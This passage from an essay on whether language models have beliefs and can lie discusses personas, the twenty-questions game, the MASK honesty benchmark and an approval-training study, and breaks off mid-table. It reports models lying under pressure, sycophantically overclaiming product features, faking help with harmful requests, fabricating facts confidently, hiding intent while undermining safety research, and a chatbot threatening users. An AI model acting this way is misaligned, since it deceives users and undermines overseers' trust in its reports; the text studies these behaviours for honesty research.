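Some of these changes may be reasonable. If several colleagues tell you that it was Palis, you have some reason to doubt your memory. But in other tests the context contained only true statements about the wrong person. For example, a model might read accurate remarks about Leibniz before a question whose answer was Newton. Those remarks are no reason to answer "Leibniz", so a model that changes its answer because of them is responding to the text's topic rather than to evidence.

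This is also why the stability of a model's answers is a poor test of whether they respond to evidence. Xu and colleagues taught a model 100 facts it had previously got wrong, and trained it to give the same answer whatever text came before the question. When that text was misleading, the model was right 60.6% of the time, compared with 30.9% and 33.4% for models taught in more usual ways. But they acknowledge that such training could entrench a mistake just as firmly. A believer should ignore the remarks about Leibniz and still revise its answer in light of a good biography of Newton. Slocum and colleagues likewise count a model as more of a believer the longer it holds out in a debate, even when its opponent has the better arguments.

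### Could the system have checked?

Shanahan holds that a believer must be able to revise its beliefs appropriately in the light of evidence from the world. A bare model has no way to check what it says, so he denies that it has beliefs "properly speaking". In his example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, then asks BOT, a simple program built on a language model. Both answer "Burundi". Unlike a bare model, Bob can look things up, ask someone who knows, or go and see, and others can correct him by standards outside him. The condition requires only a general ability to revise beliefs, so Bob would meet it even if nothing could change his mind about Burundi.

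He also considers the reply that training might have produced inner mechanisms that deserve to be called beliefs. He answers that any such mechanisms can't in themselves be sensitive to whether the predicted words are true. The experiments with truth probes suggest that this is too strong for ordinary facts, but planted facts give him some support. When researchers changed the documents, the model's state changed too, although the result of the Kansas vote had not. Most people outside Kansas also know the result only from what they have read, and someone who had read only forgeries would be wrong too, but she could then check the official count.

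A language model connected to tools can do something similar. Suppose an assistant claims that a program it has written sorts a list correctly, then runs it, gets the numbers back in the wrong order, and corrects the mistake. The model didn't choose that output, and no amount of text claiming that the program works would have changed it. A reading from an oven thermometer is independent in the same way. A search is a weaker check, since the page it finds may be no more reliable than the documents used to plant a false fact, but it at least lets one source correct another.

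Shanahan had already imagined a system that regularly consults Wikipedia and has its model edited to keep it accurate, and he granted that it would be more tempting to say such a system has beliefs. Slocum and colleagues' results are discouraging for that design, because mechanistic editing was their least successful method. Shanahan was more sympathetic to a system that forms hypotheses about a picture, checks them and is then trained not to repeat the false ones. An ordinary image model, by contrast, might label a picture "dog" only because it has detected a kennel.

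Shanahan still urged caution, because people learn language as animals who share a world and a way of life with other speakers, and no such system does. That is a good reason to expect surprises from a machine that talks like us. But he explicitly declined to defend any particular account of belief, so he hasn't shown that belief requires a shared way of life. He did argue that it requires the ability to update appropriately on evidence, and a system that runs code and corrects itself does that at least sometimes. It is less clear that such systems generally update appropriately, since models readily accept whatever a search tool returns.

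How long the correction lasts also matters. Suppose an assistant with the planted oven temperature burns a cake, reads the thermometer and concludes that 350°F is right. That conclusion is recorded in the conversation, but the model's weights don't change. In a new conversation it will recommend 450°F again unless the system has kept a note. If there is a note, the system as a whole has learned the right temperature, though the model inside it has not.

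## A game of twenty questions: who would hold the belief?

When an assistant keeps a note of the right oven temperature for a cake, the belief could belong to the whole system, including the note, or to the network alone, which would give a different temperature. There are several other candidates, and the game of twenty questions raises the possibility that none of them has a settled view.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) imagine a person playing twenty questions with a chatbot. The chatbot claims to have thought of an object, and she tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Eventually she gives up and asks what it was, and the chatbot names something that fits all its answers. She then regenerates that reply. Sometimes the chatbot names a different object that also fits.

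A person who had picked an accordion at the start would name the accordion every time we replayed the end of the game. Shanahan and his co-authors conclude that the chatbot had not picked an object at the start. It gave answers consistent with its earlier ones, which left fewer and fewer objects it could name, and it settled on one only when she asked.

In *Demystifying the oracle*, Tufino (2026) reports on a ten-question version of the game that he built for physics students, which lets players return to an earlier question and ask it again. In one game, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had already answered that its object was man-made. It then answered yes when asked whether the object was relatively small, and the game ended with a guess of a lamp, which fitted the answers. The player went back and repeated the size question 16 times, getting 14 yeses and 2 noes. When the game continued from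 a "no", it led to a car.

"Relatively small" is vague, so someone with a particular armchair in mind might also answer differently on different occasions. But the model's reasons changed too. One was that the object was compact enough to carry, and another was that such objects are typically too large. These reasons are hard to reconcile if they describe a single object.

### What would show that it had chosen

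A language model could in principle choose an object without writing it down. But its only randomness is in how it picks tokens, so the same text produces the same internal activity, apart from tiny rounding differences. If the model had chosen an object by the end of its first answer, it would have chosen the same one in both of Tufino's games. The games led to a lamp and a car, so either it hadn't chosen an object by then or its choice didn't control its later answers.

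Getting the same object every time would prove less. Suppose the earlier answers leave a model with a 60% chance of naming an accordion and a 40% chance of naming a concertina. The probability that five regenerated replies all agree is

0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.09,

so about one game in eleven would look like a game with a real choice. If a developer set the model always to pick the most probable token, the replies would agree every time, even though the model settled on the object only at the end. Consistent answers don't show that it chose in advance either. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) includes a version of the game in which a model has to pick a word from a fixed list and loses as soon as it contradicts itself. A model could win by staying consistent without ever picking a word.

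It would be better to examine the model's internal states. Claude activates a rhyme before it writes the line leading up to it, which shows that a model can settle on a word in advance. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives the example of a line that begins "His hunger" and ends with "a starving rabbit". In twenty questions, as soon as the model claims to have thought of something, researchers could look for a state that represents an accordion, replace it with one that represents a lamp, and see whether the model's later answers change.

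Shanahan and colleagues mention that a chatbot could make a real choice more simply by recording the object in a monologue that the user can't see. Many newer models write hidden reasoning before they reply. If one wrote "accordion" there, and the system kept the text for the rest of the game, the model should name the accordion every time, like a player who had written the word down. If the system deleted the reasoning after each reply, the model would have to answer the next question without that record, and might behave just like the chatbots of 2023. Neither paper reports trying this. Tufino points out that the model retains nothing between replies, and that the application sends it the conversation again each time. Whether a chatbot sticks to one object may therefore depend less on the model than on what the surrounding system keeps.

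### Role play

Shanahan and colleagues compare the object in the game to the character a chatbot plays. A chatbot is more like an improviser than an actor who has studied her part beforehand, because the opening of a conversation fits many characters and each reply rules some of them out. Users can push it towards a character its developers didn't want. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users and claimed to be in love with one.

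They call the network, together with the procedure that picks its words, a *simulator*. On their view, the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, though a character can seem to have them as part of the performance. With a chatbot, they write, it is "role-play all the way down", so it would be a mistake to take the Bing chatbot's threats as the true voice of the simulator, which has none.

They were writing mainly about base models, and they acknowledge that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down after further training. A base model can continue almost any script, but developers train an assistant to play one character in nearly every conversation. This may make the model harder to distinguish from the character, as an actor would be after playing the same part for years, on stage and off.

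### Candidates for a believer

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, whose example of "Marion Starlight" came up earlier, ask whether a language model is more like a library or a librarian. A library can hold one book claiming that goldfish forget everything within seconds and another claiming that they remember for months, without believing either. A librarian can hand over both books and still have an opinion. The trained network resembles the library, since it can write convincingly for either side. But GPT-4 invented "Marion Starlight" as a new name for Robespierre, which libraries don't do. If GPT-4 had to intend the name to refer to him, something like a librarian was at work, though it may not have been the network.

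In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers says that a system has a *quasi-belief* if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes anything. He thinks the chatbots we talk to have quasi-beliefs, but that we shouldn't attribute them to the network. Beckmann and Butlin list his reasons: the network is an abstract function, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent set of beliefs would fit it.

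The hardware is also a poor candidate for holding the belief. A company may process one message of a conversation in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, while a single chip handles many people's conversations at once. Chalmers therefore picks out the *thread*, the conversation with its accumulated memory, even if the company switches models partway through.

Beckmann and Butlin agree that a conversation is a good candidate, but they think a change of model partway through brings in a new mind. As a model reads and writes, it stores internal activity for each token and uses it in processing later ones. When Llama 3 70B makes a prediction after 100 tokens, it uses 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate links to that stored activity. A second model can't use the first one's store, so it has to read the transcript and build its own. If the switch came just after "His hunger", the plan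 to end the line on "rabbit" would be lost, and the new model might write that his hunger "grew into a lifelong habit".

They also use these links to answer the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who argues that the partner we seem to have in a conversation is an illusion, because little besides the transcript connects one step of the computation to the next. The reply is convincing on this point, but the steps can be richly connected within a conversation without the model holding a settled view. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found that a model's estimates shift as it reasons, and Tufino's player got both answers to the same question.

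The next candidate is the persona, which Beckmann and Butlin define as a stable, recognisable set of dispositions that we can interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. They draw on work by Lu and colleagues (2026), who had three models play 275 roles and averaged the internal activity for each role. The direction in this activity that most distinguished the roles ran from assistant-like ones, such as teacher and librarian, to ghosts and demons. In a conversation with repeated questions about a model's own experience, the activity drifted away from the assistant end, and the model's output eventually included claims to be conscious. When the researchers stopped the activity from drifting past a certain point, the claims disappeared. Chalmers gets emails from people who have met such a character, which he calls Aura.

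Beckmann and Butlin took one of these conversations and altered only the activity that Qwen 3 32B had stored while writing its own earlier replies, leaving the text unchanged. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The original called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered version called itself a language model every time. They describe the experiment as preliminary, but it suggests that the model maintains a character partly through internal states, rather than only working it out again from the transcript.

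If personas are believers, we still have to decide how to count them. One option is that when a conversation drifts from the assistant to Aura, one mind replaces another. But Aura can draw on everything the assistant stored, and people usually survive a change of character. After an iron rod passed through Phineas Gage's skull, his friends said he was "no longer Gage", but few would say that a different person had taken over his memories. The other option is that every conversation with Aura on the same model involves the same Aura. Someone who lost her account and coaxed Aura back in a new conversation might feel that she had found an old friend, but Aura would remember nothing about her. And if two users told Aura conflicting things about last week's news, the same mind would believe both. Beckmann and Butlin don't think this rules the option out, since a person can believe different things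 at different times. They leave three candidates open: the conversation on a single model, the persona within a conversation, and the persona across conversations.

Finally, there may be no believer, as Shanahan and colleagues held about base models. Even then, people could learn from a chatbot. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) connects his make-believe account with how we learn from scientific instruments, which aren't speakers either.

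### How settled are the assistant's views?

The case for the persona depends on the assistant's opinions being more stable than the object in twenty questions. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models a psychological questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Each model's answers varied little over ten repetitions. Telling the models "You are a philosopher" had no real effect. Telling them "You are a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes" made them rate the world as only slightly less good and safe, and slightly more alive.

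The same one-line prompts had more effect on a broader survey of subjects such as authority, morality and nature. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness and "boundless care" changed the models' answers on more than half of the survey's positions, and long conversations between models also shifted their stated views. The assistant's answers are therefore steadier on some subjects than on others. Its opinions also differ from the base model's. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B before and after post-training, the post-trained version rated the world as less good, less safe and less alive.

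Even if a model's answers are consistent, it could just be playing a part. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used truth probes to test whether a model's internal states change with the role it plays. They had Llama 3.3 70B play fifteen historical characters, including Charles Darwin, and tested it on falsehoods that people of the time believed, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether". They scaled the probe scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

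After training on 300 answers in character, the model gave the character's identity 98% of the time, but the probe's readings for the old falsehoods rose by only 0.05, to 0.43. When the researchers wrote one of these claims into the model's reply, then said that many experts disagreed and asked if it was sure, the model stood by the claim only 14% of the time. A more thorough method, which also trained the model on the character's descriptions of itself, raised the readings by 0.12, and the model stood by 62% of the claims. The largest shift came from *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave maliciously in general. It raised the readings for falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28.

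Beckmann and Butlin infer that Darwin is a shallow role, which the assistant plays much as an actor would, while the malicious character is a persona in its own right. Similarly, an assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but the model stops refusing if researchers push it deep enough into the role.

But a conversation can sometimes have a larger effect than Sturgeon and colleagues' Darwin prompt did. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that a model could represent a statement as factual at the start and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. This happened with statements related to the conversation, while the representation of general information mostly stayed the same. They think the model may be playing a role that the conversation suggests. If so, a truth probe may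 detect what the current character takes to be true. Or, as with models that researchers had told to deceive, it may detect only what the character is about to present as true.

### Whose belief must the words match?

An actress playing a weather presenter in a film can announce a dry weekend while knowing that it will rain. Her line is false, but she isn't lying. A con man who poses as a doctor is also playing a part, but he lies when he tells patients that his useless pills will cure them, because they don't know it is a performance. Both performers have beliefs that we can compare with their words. People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms are in the same position as the patients, but if Shanahan and colleagues are right, there is no one behind the chatbot's part whose beliefs we could compare with its answers.

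They can still distinguish kinds of false statement by the part a chatbot is playing. Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and it tells a user that France are the world champions. On their view, the model is playing a helpful person who believes this, though it doesn't believe it itself, so the statement resembles an honest mistake. They expect such answers to stay much the same when a user regenerates them, and invented answers to vary widely.

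A deceptive role is harder to detect. In another of their examples, someone prompts a base model to play a crooked car dealer. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage, so the dealer deceives the first about the age and the second about the mileage. An investigator could expose this by playing each buyer in turn. But whether she has caught anyone being insincere depends on who holds the belief. If the dealer is one persona across conversations, he has contradicted himself. If each conversation has its own believer, she has found two speakers who disagree, and each may believe what it told her. She would then need evidence of insincerity from within a single conversation, such as an internal state that marks the dealer's claim as false.

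When an assistant plays Darwin, its words match what Darwin believed but not what the model itself represents as true. This doesn't make the assistant insincere, because the user asked for a performance. When it answers as itself, its words should match the assistant's beliefs, if personas have beliefs, or the conversation's beliefs, if Chalmers is right. If the network were the believer, it would often be unclear what the words should match, since the same network can support Darwin, the assistant and Aura.

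The chatbot's first claim in twenty questions, that it has thought of an object, may be true within the game. A novelist can likewise write that a man has a favourite song without deciding which one, and no reader feels cheated. But Amanda Guinzburg wasn't playing a game when ChatGPT insisted that it was reading every word of her essay. ChatGPT was playing a careful reader, and that character would have believed the claim. The claim was still false, and learning that the character was sincere would not have comforted her.

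## Statements made under pressure: can a model lie or be sincere?

The con man with the useless pills is lying because he says the opposite of what he believes. To catch a language model doing the same, we need evidence of its view besides the statement we suspect. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) looks for this evidence by asking a model about the same fact in two settings, one neutral and one that gives it a reason to say something false.

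### Asking twice

One of their propositions is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, which is true because the rate was 11.4%. The researchers first tell the model only that it is a helpful assistant, then ask it a neutral question about the proposition three times. If the answers agree, they ask two related questions, and they credit the model with a belief only if those answers are consistent with the earlier ones. In a separate conversation, they give it a *pressure prompt*, a human-written description of a realistic situation where the truth is inconvenient. For example, the model might have to draft a press statement or a grant proposal.

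Another language model then records which answer each reply gives, and a program compares the answers. If the model says the rate was above 5% when asked neutrally but denies it under pressure, Ren and colleagues count this as a lie. If it denies it both times, they count it as honest but inaccurate. They labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on 86.4% of them.

The 1,500 items put pressure on the model in six ways. Some give it a role in which a well-known fact is awkward, and others give it private information and encourage it to tell the user something else. The rest push it to stand by a falsehood it has already told, make up statistics, continue a draft that contains false claims, or write disinformation. According to Scale Labs' *MASK*, a ranking of models by the company that helped build the test, the prompt writers tried their prompts on seven models of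 the time to find prompts that worked. The results therefore don't measure how often models lie in ordinary use.

Ren and colleagues tested about thirty models. Five of them give an idea of the range:

| Model | Lied | Explicitly honest | Lied at least once in ten runs | Accurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 35.8% | 23.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 42.1% | 82.2% |
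| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 63.0% | 78.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 49.2% | 23.2% | 61.9% | 66.0% |
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly). They also tended to be less honest (a correlation of −0.60). Llama 3.2 1B illustrates part of the reason. It rarely lied, but on almost three-quarters of the items it either gave no clear answer under pressure or had no consistent belief to contradict.

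When Ren and colleagues left out the items where a model had no belief, the correlation between scale and honesty was weaker but still negative. It disappeared on a version of this measure that used ten runs of each prompt. In an online post about *The MASK Benchmark*, they say they are confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

Newer models do much better. Scale Labs reports honesty scores from about 42% to 96% on a private set of 500 items, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 95.3% when it reasons before answering. Reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 72.3% to 82.1%, but more reasoning made no clear difference to the score of OpenAI's o3-mini. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own results, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that the model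 lied slightly more often than Mythos Preview and Claude Sonnet 5, but less often than the other models compared. Since size alone hadn't made models more honest, the gains probably come from changes in training, which is also how Ren and colleagues explain the differences they found in 2025.

A model can score high without usually telling the truth, because the score is the share of items on which it did not lie. A model that refused every request would get 100%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4% in the original study but was explicitly honest on only 47.6% of items. When a reader of *The MASK Benchmark* raised this, the team replied that they meant to measure only outright falsehoods and that they count lies of omission as evasion. It seems fair to call it evasion when a press officer says "No comment", but too lenient when one tells reporters that a drug passed five trials and doesn't mention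 that it failed a sixth.

The test can also miss lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes giving whole conversations to a language model and asking whether the speaker had lied. This judging model often found lies in replies that MASK had labelled honest, because the model being tested can tell the truth about the poverty rate and lie about something else. These misses matter less for comparing models than for deciding whether a particular reply is a lie.

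A good score also does not guarantee honesty elsewhere. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) measured how often models pretend to help with harmful requests but give useless answers. Across nine models, how often they did this was not significantly related to how often they lied on MASK, though nine models are too few to rule out a modest link. *Lies We Can See* (2026) similarly found no significant relation, across twelve models, between honesty on MASK and success as an impostor in a game of deception. However, the game tested how well models deceive, not how readily they do it.

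### Lie, role or unstable answer

Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing is pushing it to deceive. An interpretationist would also want evidence that the belief affects the model's decisions, and a representationalist would want to find the internal state behind it. The neutral questions establish that the assistant has a settled answer. There are at least three possible explanations for why the model contradicts that answer under pressure. It may be lying, it may be speaking as a different character, or its answer may have been less settled than it seemed.

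The ten repeated runs are useful for judging how much of this is chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of items in a single run. If each of these lies were a random slip, equally likely on any item, then in ten runs it would have lied at least once on

1 − (1 − 0.266)¹⁰ ≈ 95%

of them. The actual figure was 42.1%. On the items where it lied at all, it must have lied in roughly six runs out of ten, so particular prompts were producing the false statements quite regularly.

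A prompt could also regularly produce a false statement by changing what the model takes to be true. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by excluding prompts that claimed to present new evidence. But Xu and colleagues found with their questions about Newton and Leibniz that even irrelevant text can change an answer that seemed certain. Ren and colleagues followed up GPT-4o's replies with a message that took the pressure off and asked whether what it had said was true. Its answers matched the researchers' own verdicts 83.6% of the time. So the pressure usually hadn't changed its view for the rest of the conversation, but we still don't know what it took to be true while it was writing, because it may have recognized a false statement only when asked about it afterward.

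*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that shifting Llama 3.3 70B's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty raised its MASK score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. The gains were largest for well-known facts and facts in the prompt, and smaller for made-up statistics. The model could evidently avoid falsehoods in the same situations where it had stated them. But the shift may have worked by pulling the model out of the role it was playing, so the result doesn't show whether the role or a readiness to lie caused the original falsehoods.

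Playing a role doesn't excuse every false statement, as the con man shows. Whether it does depends on what the character knows. Suppose a company tells a model in private instructions that a heater failed its safety test, and the model, acting as the company's sales agent, tells a customer that it passed. The agent was told the truth a few lines earlier, so we can't defend it as an honest character who is mistaken. About a quarter of Scale Labs' items work this way. They include no neutral questions because the fact is already in the prompt, so there is no need to compare what the model says in different conversations. However, this method assumes that the model believes its instructions.

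### What makes a false statement a lie

Ren and colleagues take their definition of lying from a 2008 survey by the philosopher James Mahon. A liar makes a statement she believes to be false and intends her audience to accept it as true. Lying differs from bullshit, where the speaker may have no view about whether the statement is true.

Their experiment tests the first half of the definition. For the second half, they wrote situations in which a false reply could plausibly mislead someone, but they didn't check whether the model intended it to. A text can mislead people without its writer lying. An interpreter who translates a politician's lie into French knows that the sentence is false and that the audience may believe it, but the politician is the liar. The items that ask a model to continue a false draft or write disinformation are a little like this. The user who asks for the text may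 well know it is false, and any victims are people the user later shows it to. The model is helping with a deception, which may be just as bad, but it isn't obviously lying.

We could test for an intention to deceive by changing what the audience knows. In the heater example, suppose the customer has already read the test report. A sales agent trying to deceive her would have to give up the claim that the heater passed, or find a cleverer one. If the model made the same claim whether or not the customer had read the report, that would look less like an attempt to change her mind and more like a habit of writing what sales agents write.

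There is some evidence that models' lies depend on what they prefer. Ren and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet with its cash and falsifying a financial report. The more strongly a model preferred the honest outcomes, the less it tended to lie on MASK. They suggest that a model lies when it prefers some other goal to honesty. An interpretationist should take this seriously, because it connects two different kinds of behaviour. But the correlation was only moderate, and training a model to sound upright could have produced both the honest choices and the lower rate of lying.

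Some philosophers think that lying doesn't require an intention to deceive. A girl might spill ink in front of her teacher and then tell him that she never touched the bottle. She can't hope to convince him, but many people would still say that she is lying. On this view, to lie is to *assert* something one believes to be false, so whether a model can lie depends on whether it can assert anything.

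### Can a model assert anything?

According to one account, asserting something means expressing a belief, or at least presenting oneself as having it. A model could then assert sincerely if it had beliefs and its sentences expressed them. If it had no beliefs, its sentences might still seem to express some, as a parrot's do, but there would be no actual beliefs for them to match or misrepresent.

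Other philosophers define assertion by the rule that governs it. Timothy Williamson's rule is that we should assert only what we know. Jennifer Lackey's rule is less strict. As Zheng and colleagues explain it, a speaker should assert only what it is reasonable for her to believe, and should do so at least partly because it is reasonable. ChatGPT's invented court cases break both rules, if the rules apply to it. Being able to check its sentences against the rules doesn't show that they apply, since we can also check a stopped clock against the time. Being subject to a rule seems to involve being open to criticism for breaking it, and it isn't clear what this would mean for a model.

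A third account treats assertion as a commitment. If you tell a friend that the last bus leaves at eleven, you owe her a reason if she doubts it, a correction if you find out otherwise, and perhaps an apology if she has to walk home. A chatbot can give reasons and correct mistakes within a conversation, but in the next one it may have no record of what it said. It also has no money or friends to lose by saying something false.

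In *AI Assertion* (2025), Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn combine parts of these ideas. For a system to make assertions, they require that its outputs have the function of describing how things are, and that those it deals with can sanction it. A base model fails because its outputs lack this function. They allow that training for correctness may supply the function, but hold that the people who talk to the resulting model still can't sanction it.

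Developers arguably penalise models for mistakes by training them on users' complaints, but that training changes a later version of the network, after the conversation containing the mistake has ended. Whether this counts as sanctioning the speaker depends on whether the speaker was the network, the persona or the conversation. A persona that persisted from one version to the next would be the most plausible candidate for having learned from the penalty.

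Reto Gubelmann makes a more general objection in a 2024 paper on language models and agency. He argues that using language is a way of acting, that acting requires intentions, and that only autonomous organisms have intentions. On his view, language models are mechanisms whose purposes come from outside, so for now they can't perform any speech act, including lying. The argument depends largely on the link between intentions and organisms. Someone who attributes intentions because they explain behaviour will see no reason to ask whether the thing behaving is alive, and will want to know what requiring an autonomous organism adds. Gubelmann does allow that a future system might be autonomous without being biological.

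If the model isn't speaking, perhaps somebody is speaking through it, as a company does through a press officer. This describes what happened in court in Mata's case well. ChatGPT wrote the citations, but Peter LoDuca put his name to them, and Judge Castel held the lawyers responsible. The description fits less well when nobody puts their name to the output. When ChatGPT wrote to Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading every word of her essay, she wasn't speaking to herself through it, and nobody at OpenAI knew the essay existed. OpenAI may be responsible for the claim, as a manufacturer is for a faulty product, but that doesn't mean OpenAI asserted it.

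In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne reject both this view and Mallory's make-believe. They think there are strong reasons both for and against saying that chatbots assert things, and they propose that chatbots make *proto-assertions*. They compare chatbots to small children, who say how things are before they can take on everything that adult assertion involves. The comparison is helpful because it allows for speakers who meet only some of the conditions for assertion. A three-year-old who says that the dog ate the biscuits can be insincere long before anyone could hold her to a promise. But children develop into full speakers, and how far chatbots will do the same depends on what developers build.

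### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

A contradiction on MASK is rather like Moore's absurd sentence split across two conversations. In one, the model's answer is that the poverty rate was below 5%, and in the other, its answer implies that it doesn't believe this. Moore's sentence is absurd only because the same speaker asserts both halves. Zheng and colleagues tested whether language models understand this connection between asserting and believing.

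Researchers had a language model generate statements about ordinary objects, such as gates and crates, selected 200 by hand, and followed each with "but I don't believe that" (a form of Moore's paradox), "but that's okay" or "but it isn't". They then told twelve models that a woman called Robin had sincerely said the whole sentence, and asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models judged the sentences ending in "but that's okay" the most sensible and those ending in "but it isn't" the least, with the Moore sentences in between, as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference, so the models hadn't just memorised particular phrases.

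When Robin was instead reading the first half from a worksheet and adding her own comment, the models' acceptance of Moore's sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering and 40 when they didn't. Acceptance of the harmless sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points. In another test, Robin said in the same classroom, "It's my turn, but I don't believe that". She wasn't reading the first half of that sentence, and acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without it. Most models' answers therefore depended on whether Robin was asserting the words she didn't believe.

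The models could have reached these verdicts by thinking about Robin or by remembering what philosophers say about such sentences. To find out, Zheng and colleagues described twelve situations that differed in the facts, Robin's evidence, her beliefs and what she was doing. They asked each model what Robin would say in each situation. Separately, they asked which situations she might be in if she had said Moore's sentence. The two sets of answers should fit together, because

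P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation).

If Robin would never say the sentence in a certain situation, the last factor is zero, so hearing her say it should rule that situation out.

In one case, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe, but it frightens her and she believes that it isn't. Most of the models expected her to follow her belief against her evidence and say that it isn't safe, rather than say Moore's sentence, "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that". Yet when they were told that she had said Moore's sentence, many of them judged that she might well be in this situation. With reasoning, the models in each family failed to rule out between 27% and 58% of the situations that their own answers about Robin excluded. Without reasoning, the range was 2% to 34%.

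These figures may somewhat overstate the models' confusion. The researchers had to choose a probability below which a rating counted as "never", and their cutoffs ranged from 4% to 15% depending on the model. But a listener who knows that Robin has just said something odd can sensibly consider a situation in which she would say it 3% of the time.

The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion, though. Zheng and colleagues examined 1,741 pieces of reasoning. When the sentence came without context, the models cited Moore's paradox, or the rule that asserting implies believing, and then rejected the sentence in 70% of cases. In the situations where the sentence is acceptable, they mostly found another way to read it. No piece of reasoning derived what Robin could properly assert from her evidence and beliefs. In the skywalk case, Claude Haiku 5.5 cited the rule every time and rejected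 the sentence about half the time, even though the sentence makes sense in her situation. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

None of this directly shows whether the models are sincere. Small children say what they believe without being able to explain why Moore's sentence is odd, and a con man may understand what asserting requires and still lie. But it is a reason not to be impressed when a model explains sincerity well, since it may have learned the explanation the same way it learned the date of a battle.

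### Insincerity we could establish today

The most convincing evidence would come from within one conversation, because we then don't have to decide whether two conversations share a believer. Suppose the model selling heaters reports to its manager that the heater failed the safety test, tells the customer that it passed, and stops saying so to customers who have seen the report. It has used the true information or said the opposite, depending on which was useful. An interpretationist would have about as much reason to call this a lie as if a human sales agent had done it. Someone who agrees with Gubelmann would not call it a lie, but could still predict what the model will tell the next customer.

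A model's written reasoning can provide similar evidence when the model plans one thing in it and tells the user another. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose results Anthropic reproduces, had models continue work in which they had already been undermining safety research. It found mismatches between reasoning and output at rates of 1.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 15.6% for Claude Mythos 5. Each case has to be examined individually, because a mismatch may be an attempt to conceal something or may only mean that the reasoning didn't guide the output.

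A model can also be insincere about how sure it is. If it presents an answer as certain when it thinks the answer is only 50% likely to be right, it misrepresents its degree of belief, even if the answer is correct. Anthropic found a "surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. On a set of factual questions without search, Opus 5 gave more right answers than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but also more wrong ones, because it declined to answer less often. The wrong answers alone don't show insincerity, since the model may have believed them.

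Anthropic also used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short, plain-language descriptions. In some cases where Opus 5 was inventing facts, the descriptions indicated that it represented them as fabrications. Mata's case lacked this kind of evidence, so nobody could say whether ChatGPT had represented the six decisions as invented while writing them. The evidence from Opus 5 is still tentative. Most of the conversations came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic had selected them because they already looked worrying. The descriptions may also be wrong. To test them, researchers would have to change the internal activity and see whether the model stopped inventing facts or said it was unsure.

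Sincerity is harder to establish than insincerity. A statement might match what a model believes only by coincidence, as when the model agrees with a user who happens to be right. To call the statement sincere, we would want to know that the model made it *because* of the belief. Researchers could test this by changing the internal state that represents the belief, keeping the question and the pressure the same, and checking whether the statement changes too. Guinzburg's conversation can no longer be tested this way. We know that ChatGPT's claim to be reading every word of her essay was false, because it hadn't opened the essay, but nobody recorded its internal state when it made the claim.

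## Training for approval and training for accuracy: can a model try to tell the truth?

When ChatGPT told Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading every word of her essay, it gave the answer she would have liked to be true. Developers train assistants partly on what users and raters approve of, so training may have rewarded answers like that many times. Hicks, Humphries and Slater were thinking mainly of prediction training when they called ChatGPT's output bullshit. Training on people's ratings and training on checked answers may each have changed what models aim at, and the two can have very different effects when the truth is unwelcome.

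### Selling a television

In *Machine Bullshit*, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues studied training for approval by making language models sales assistants in an imaginary online shop. A customer who wants an OLED television, for example, sees three products and their prices. The assistant also has a list of each product's features, which may or may not include the type of screen. The researchers varied this entry for the cheapest product, because the customer most wants to hear about a cheap television with the right screen. They made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, 3,600 in total, in which the product had the feature, lacked it, or had no entry for it.

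They compared two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, with versions that developers had trained further for users' immediate satisfaction. Another language model read each reply and recorded what the assistant had claimed. Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature in these percentages of cases:

| Assistant's information | Before training for approval | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
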